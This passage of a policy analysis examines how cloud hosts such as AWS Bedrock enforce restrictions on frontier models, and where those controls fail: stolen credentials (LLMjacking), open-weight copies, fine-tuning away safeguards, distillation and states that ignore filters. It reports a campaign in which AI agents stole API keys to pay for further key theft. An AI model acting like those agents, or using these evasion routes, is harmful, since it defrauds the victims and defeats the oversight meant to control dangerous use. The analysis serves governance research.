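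Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider, as one alternative, having the host look for unusual amounts of inference, since some harmful tasks, such as searching large codebases for vulnerabilities, may use a lot of it. They doubt that harmful use would always stand out from ordinary heavy use. For example, a bank checking its own software could produce the same pattern as a criminal searching someone else's.

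They find a combination of signals more promising. If a classifier flags a customer's requests and the customer's usage also jumps, the host could inspect a limited set of records, unless both signals fit the known work of a verified customer. On Bedrock, the bank's approval for Mythos could explain a surge in security questions, while the same surge from a florist would justify an inspection. This comparison requires customer identity, classifier results and usage records in one place, so Anthropic and AWS have to share information when Anthropic verifies the customer and AWS keeps the customer's traffic.

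#### Privacy

A host that checks what customers are doing may have to read their work. *Compute Monitoring* warns that governments could require compute providers to open and disclose customers' data, not just records of their computing use and transactions. The risk is greater for inference than for training, because prompts can contain medical notes, legal advice or unpublished research.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that a host could keep and inspect specific records only when an accurate automated check indicates serious misuse, such as work on a pathogen. AWS's rule for OpenAI's models is already close to this, while Anthropic's condition for Fable favours detection over privacy. Lawmakers would have to decide how much privacy to give up for better detection.

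Goemans and colleagues cite an objection that know-your-customer rules, which would make cloud companies check customers' identities, conflict with privacy law. They also question whether monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially workable. Nine of the eleven authors work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is a cloud host and would bear some of the cost. Their doubt is still reasonable, because the host would have to check millions of lawful requests to find a few harmful ones.

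#### Customers who go elsewhere

If one country makes its cloud companies check every customer, some customers will buy from companies in another. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, warns that providers and developers may move to places with less oversight, and presents international cooperation as a way to reduce this risk. When several cloud companies host the same closed model, its developer can solve much of the problem by itself. Anthropic applies its retention condition for Fable on every cloud, so a customer who dislikes it on Bedrock gains little by switching to Google.

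Customers can switch to another developer's model or download an open-weight one, so stricter duties for hosts would work best where the restricted model can do something the alternatives cannot. Such duties might also drive away harmless customers who value privacy without stopping a determined attacker, who could use a stolen account.

#### Who judges the danger

Heim and colleagues also assume that a cloud company can be trusted with the authority it would get. AWS employees are not elected or appointed to judge threats to national security, and a customer cut off by mistake may be able to complain only to the company's support desk. The Cloud Security Act would let a provider report its suspicions to the Commerce Department, so officials could investigate before acting. Kessler described a similar process after the June order, telling Congress that the government had relied on its own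 evaluation of the models and not on a phone call. Such a process would limit the host to reporting a concern, but the public cannot check how much the government's evaluation added to Amazon's warning.

A host's business interests can affect its decisions even when the rules are clear, and Amazon is Anthropic's host, investor and competitor. If the law made AWS a verifier, AWS could learn more about who uses its rivals' models and for what. If AWS had to enforce the rules, it could be slow to act against a developer in which it has invested, or quick to act against one that threatens Amazon's own Nova models. It also loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer.

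A regulator could require AWS to record the reason for each suspension and let an independent auditor compare how it treats Nova, Claude and other developers' models. Customers could have a right to appeal to someone outside the company. These safeguards would cost money and would not remove the conflict of interest, but they would make favouritism easier to detect than it is now, when unpublished contracts govern withdrawals.

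## Where a restriction at the host stops working

A host can refuse a request only if it receives the request and recognises that a rule forbids it. A company that runs the weights on its own machines never sends the host a request, and requests from a stolen account look permitted because the account is approved. Other users switch to a different model that does the job nearly as well, or got the answers they wanted before the restriction began.

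### Copies the host does not run

A customer that loses access to an open-weight model on Bedrock can still run its own copy. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model that runs on a customer's own machine, with no link to a commercial service, has no shared system through which anyone could monitor it. Licensing and identity checks at a cloud platform don't apply to that copy. Some networks also split each request among many computers, sometimes in different countries, so each operator handles only a fragment.

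Safety training offers limited protection here because whoever holds the weights can train the model further. Ansari cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that this extra training, called fine-tuning, can disable a model's safeguards. Filters that run outside the model still work after fine-tuning, but only while someone other than the user operates the service.

A customer who rents a server and installs the weights there is still AWS's customer, but AWS cannot read what the model is doing. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring the content of such work might require advances in confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data hidden even while processing it. AWS can see how heavily the chips are working and how much data they exchange. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that researchers have used such signals to identify AI training jobs with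 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work, and the host cannot learn what answers a finished model gives by recognising a training job.

In 2024 AWS introduced Custom Model Import, which lets customers upload their own weights for certain model architectures and run them through Bedrock. AWS can still suspend the account, but the developer of the original model is not involved, and the customer may have trained away the model's safeguards before uploading the weights.

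For model copies running outside any cloud platform, Ansari looks to controls built into the chips. One proposal is a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a licensed limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to make them widespread. Even if chipmakers started now, the chips would not be common before about 2032, and people could keep using older ones.

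Closed models raise a milder version of the problem, because several hosts may sell the same model on different terms. According to Ansari, Google stores prompts and answers for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos, whatever the developer's practice. In some contexts the rule also covers Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions. In November, AWS stored nothing from Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, so a customer who objected to Google's rule could buy the model from AWS. A customer refused by one provider can also divide its work among others. The developer can prevent this by setting the same condition on every host, as Anthropic does with retention for Fable.

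A rule can also miss an older version of the model. On 19 June, a week after Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some early testers could still use Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. Some users may have kept the preview because the licence requirement covered the two newer models. Anthropic may also have decided to keep it only for US organisations, since Cisco and Dragos are American.

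### What a restriction gains when substitutes exist

Keeping someone from a model prevents only the harm that person could not do with the next-best model. A government or developer can estimate the benefit like this:

gain = (misusers actually stopped) × (extra harm each could do per month with the restricted model) × (months until a substitute catches up) − (cost to legitimate users)

How soon a substitute catches up depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The example below assumes a four-month lag, a rough figure for 2026 that will be wrong for some tasks. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a new model, and a restriction stops 60 of them while the other 40 get around it with borrowed accounts. Each person could do 10 units of harm a month with the new model and 7 with the best open one.

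| Method (invented figures) | Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore substitutes | 60 × 10 × 4 | 2,400 units |
| Subtract what the open model can already do | 60 × 3 × 4 | 720 units |
| Also let the open model catch up steadily over the four months | 60 × 1.5 × 4 | 360 units |

Counting the substitute reduces the benefit by 85 per cent, before subtracting any losses to legitimate users. If the government also waited three months, the gap would have shrunk from 3 units to 0.75, with one month left before it closed. The restriction would then prevent about 22 units of harm, a sixteenth of what it would have prevented if imposed on the first day.

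By this reasoning, the June order came when a restriction is most useful, three days after release. But timing matters only if there is extra harm to prevent, and Anthropic in effect argued that there was none for the exploit in Amazon's report when it compared the model with weaker ones.

The formula leaves out what defenders do with the time. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies that maintain important software, those companies could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. A repaired flaw stays repaired after open models catch up, so a short delay can have a lasting benefit. This is the best argument for restricting a model that will soon have rivals, but it holds only if defenders use the head start.

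The lag is hard to measure, because a user can improve a weaker model by paying for more computing. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. In another case, a technique that combines many attempts helped a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen family match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A fair comparison would therefore test the substitute with the budget an attacker might have. An attacker can also add software that lets a model use tools and check its own work, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it.

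Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what such add-ons can achieve. Many of the most impressive results used frontier or near-frontier models, including Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people become able to cause serious harm, even if the best results still come from the newest models. A restriction can limit access to an ability that only the newest models have, but it becomes less useful as cheaper models acquire that ability. According to Ansari, the training computation needed to reach a given level falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before, so later developers can match a restricted model with much less computation.

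### Stolen and resold access

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models LLMjacking. In 2026, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant handled several cases at finance, retail, technology and transport companies. Thieves ran up bills of as much as $1 million, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

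Some thieves supply resellers, including one service that advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. Google's analysts concluded that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

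Resale of stolen access undermines rules about location, ownership and nationality. A buyer might work for a company that Anthropic bars, in a country where Anthropic does not sell. The host sees only the victim's account, which may have an American address and American owners and so appear to comply.

The trade was already organised a year earlier. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The researchers linked the attacks to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. Decoys attract attacks by design, so these figures indicate how many attempts thieves make but not how often they succeed against real companies.

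#### Thefts on Bedrock

In November 2025, according to the security company Sysdig, an intruder used an exposed login to take over a company's AWS account in less than ten minutes and then ran several models on Bedrock (Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*). AWS replied that its services had "operated as designed" and that customers should secure their accounts (HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*). The services did operate as designed in the sense that AWS had checked the credentials and the account's permissions allowed the calls, but those checks are little help to a government trying to control who uses a model.

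An intruder with administrator rights can also change the customer's own rules, including the list of approved models and the data-retention mode. But the intruder cannot grant the account an approval that only AWS or Anthropic can give, and so cannot use Mythos through an account that lacks access to it.

In an older test of how quickly a host reacts, the security company Permiso deliberately published an AWS key in June 2024, and strangers tried to use it within minutes (SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*). AWS noticed the leak and warned Permiso the same day but did not restrict the key until 1 August. About 40 days after the leak, someone sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play chatbot. These dates suggest that the restriction did not stop the use of Bedrock at the time. AWS may have tightened its response since,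 and AWS said the experiment deliberately ignored security advice.

More recently, Amazon reported a theft campaign run largely by AI agents. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, the agents stole access keys from poorly protected AI applications and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon discovered the campaign when the agents sent records of their work to its decoy systems. The records named hundreds of targets, though the attackers had not necessarily broken into all of them. Amazon attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China, based on the language of the instructions, the time-zone settings, and the choice of targets and tools. Other attackers could imitate some of these clues. If Amazon is right, people in a country where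 Anthropic refuses to sell were using AI models through stolen keys, although the report does not establish that Claude was one of them.

#### What the host can still do

The host or the victim can cancel a stolen login once either notices the theft. The $60 reselling service announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled their logins, but it could reopen with new keys.

Quotas limit the damage in the meantime. AWS sets quotas for each model in each Region, according to Ansari. If the victim in Google's example had been limited to 50,000 calls a day, the thief would have reached the limit after about 48 minutes. A company that normally makes a million calls a day could not operate under such a low limit, so quotas work best on accounts with small, predictable needs.

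Most stolen access is to models that anyone can buy, so the thief mainly gains free use and anonymity. An account approved for Mythos is more valuable to a thief because it gives access to a model the thief cannot buy. There are far fewer of these accounts, so they are easier to watch.

A shared account is harder to detect than a stolen one. If an approved company lets a barred affiliate use its account, the company has no reason to complain about the bill or cancel the login. AWS would have to notice a change in the account's behaviour, or an auditor would have to find the arrangement in the company's records.

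### The reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) noted that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

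Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems but did not confirm the details. It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web.

If the account is accurate, the weak point was someone who had legitimate access for another purpose, not the allow-list of customers. Bloomberg's story concerned a vendor, and published reports do not suggest that AWS let an unapproved account through on Bedrock. People with such access exist at every approved organisation and at the companies that work for it.

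This risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. By June, Anthropic had reportedly given about 160 organisations access to Mythos. As an illustration, if each had a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking access, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 80 per cent. Anthropic can reduce that chance by admitting fewer organisations or requiring better security from each, and it can shut off a leak once it knows about it. In this case, the group had apparently used the model for two weeks before the story appeared.

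### Copying a model through its answers

Withdrawing a model cannot undo distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected from the original. The rival gets no new answers, but it keeps the ones it saved and the model it trained on them.

At the rate of the theft Google described, a single account could make 4.5 million calls in three days, slightly less time than Fable 5 was available in June. This suggests that withdrawing a model after several days could be too late to stop a well-prepared copier. There is no evidence here that anyone copied Fable 5 that week, and Anthropic's own limits might have prevented it.

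To distill a model, a rival needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough computing power to train it. The trained model learns only from the answers the rival collects. Fable's filters block many requests about exploits and biological harm, so a rival copying Fable would get few examples of the work that worries governments most. Mythos would be a better source, but few accounts can reach it.

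Distillation also reduces the value of other restrictions. If open-weight developers train on answers from closed models, their models improve faster and their lag behind closed models shrinks. In the earlier example, cutting the lag from four months to two would halve the harm prevented, from 360 units to 180. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to stop large-scale copying.

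The host can act only during the copying. Quotas slow the copier down, and retained traffic can reveal an account that works through thousands of systematically varied questions. Anthropic's classifiers also block some requests for the model's internal reasoning, which would be especially useful to a copier. If the copier divides its questions among many accounts or several hosts, each account looks more ordinary.

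### Ansari's ratings of the controls

In *Beyond Training*, published on 10 September 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI models at inference by how close each is to commercial use. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the information is true, and seven enforce limits. The ratings are based mainly on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, collected in May.

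| Rating | What it means | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Checking which account sent a request |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs about two or three years of integration or expansion | 2 | Hardware proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take 5 to 10 years | 2 | A mathematical proof that an answer came from a stated computation |
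| Speculative | Only a concept, with no working version in production | 1 | Measuring energy use per request for regulatory purposes |

Ansari rates output filters "currently deployable" because companies sell them, even though Bedrock customers can switch off their own Guardrails. Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that runs it, the user who sends requests, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. On Bedrock, AWS is the deployer for most purposes.

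Each mechanism is rated adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each adversary. These totals count the "adequate" ratings in the full matrix, out of 20.

| Adversary's capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The counts for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because many of the mechanisms do not apply to them. The counts for users and deployers are more informative. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a highly capable deployer, such as a state that runs the model itself. Ansari rates 17 inadequate against such a deployer and three partial: hardware proof, signatures on the model's use of tools, and rate limits. A state with its own copy can ignore the platform's filters, logs and off-switch.

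The partial rating for rate limits is hard to accept. Ansari argues that a state would still need a platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state with the weights and enough chips could do so on its own, with no outside quota.

Other ratings are higher against more capable deployers, who should be harder to control. Ansari rates counting each request's text as inadequate against a weak deployer but partial against a stronger one, and hardware proof as partial against a weak deployer but adequate against a medium one. Small differences between the totals may therefore mean little.

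The checks on the ratings were also limited. A second researcher independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, matching the original rating on five and differing by one step on the other two. Ansari reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

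The finding that no mechanism is adequate against a powerful state rests on Ansari's judgement alone, because nobody else rated the adversary matrix. The reasoning is persuasive even without the scores, since a host's controls work only if the host operates them. Ansari also searched AWS's user guide of about 4,800 pages by keyword instead of reading it in full, and may have missed details about Bedrock.

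Ansari is more favourable to cloud platforms when they cooperate. The same taxonomy compares regulation by one country, agreements between countries, voluntary industry rules and control by platforms. Ansari counts ten mechanisms as primary tools for platforms, more than in any other setting, because a platform can meter, filter, limit or refuse all the traffic that passes through it.

### The same controls against five users

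These controls work best with careless employees, who might paste a confidential contract into the wrong model or leave an expensive program running overnight but are not trying to get around the rules. An employer can limit their roles and correct mistakes it finds in the logs.

A barred company has a reason to look for another way in, unless an open model such as Qwen meets its needs. The host's best chance to stop it is at sign-up or verification, before it has an approved account or help from someone who has one.

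A state can train its own model, run open weights, steal the weights of a closed model or pose as an ordinary customer, and it can do several of these at once. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in 2025, so even a state may depend on a company's hosted model. While it does, the company can watch its requests and close its accounts, but it loses that control if the state obtains the weights.

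A host that refuses to cooperate already has the model weights. Anthropic could sue, stop supplying new models and classifiers, or ask a government to intervene, but all of these take time. Hardware proof of what the host runs might reveal that a filter is missing, but it would not restore the filter.

The table applies to a closed model on Bedrock. Each entry is a judgement based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

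| Control | Careless employee | Barred company | Credential thief | State | Uncooperative host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own permissions | Work if they cover both endpoints | No effect, because the company sets them | Limit a stolen login unless it has administrator rights | No effect on accounts the state controls | Host can ignore them |
| Account approval | Little effect once the employer has approval | Works unless the company borrows an approved account | Works only if the victim lacks approval | Slows access, but a state can use stolen logins or front companies | Host can admit anyone |
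| Location and ownership rules | Little effect | Work if the company's owners are known | Fail, because the host checks the victim | Stop known state-owned companies | Host can skip the checks |
| Usage quotas | Limit accidental overuse | Limit how much it can copy | Limit losses until someone notices | Limit use of the hosted model | Host can raise them |
| Request filters | Block many dangerous requests | Block many dangerous requests | Block many, unless the victim's account has filters lifted | Weaker, because a state can spend heavily on finding bypasses | Host can switch them off |
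| Retention and review | Can reveal mistakes afterwards | Can reveal unusual use | Can reveal a change in the account's behaviour | Can reveal some hosted use | Host controls the records |
| Withdrawal of the model | Works | Works, but leaves saved answers and substitutes | Works, though cancelling the login affects fewer people | Ends hosted use but not use of a stolen copy | Needs a court or government to compel it |
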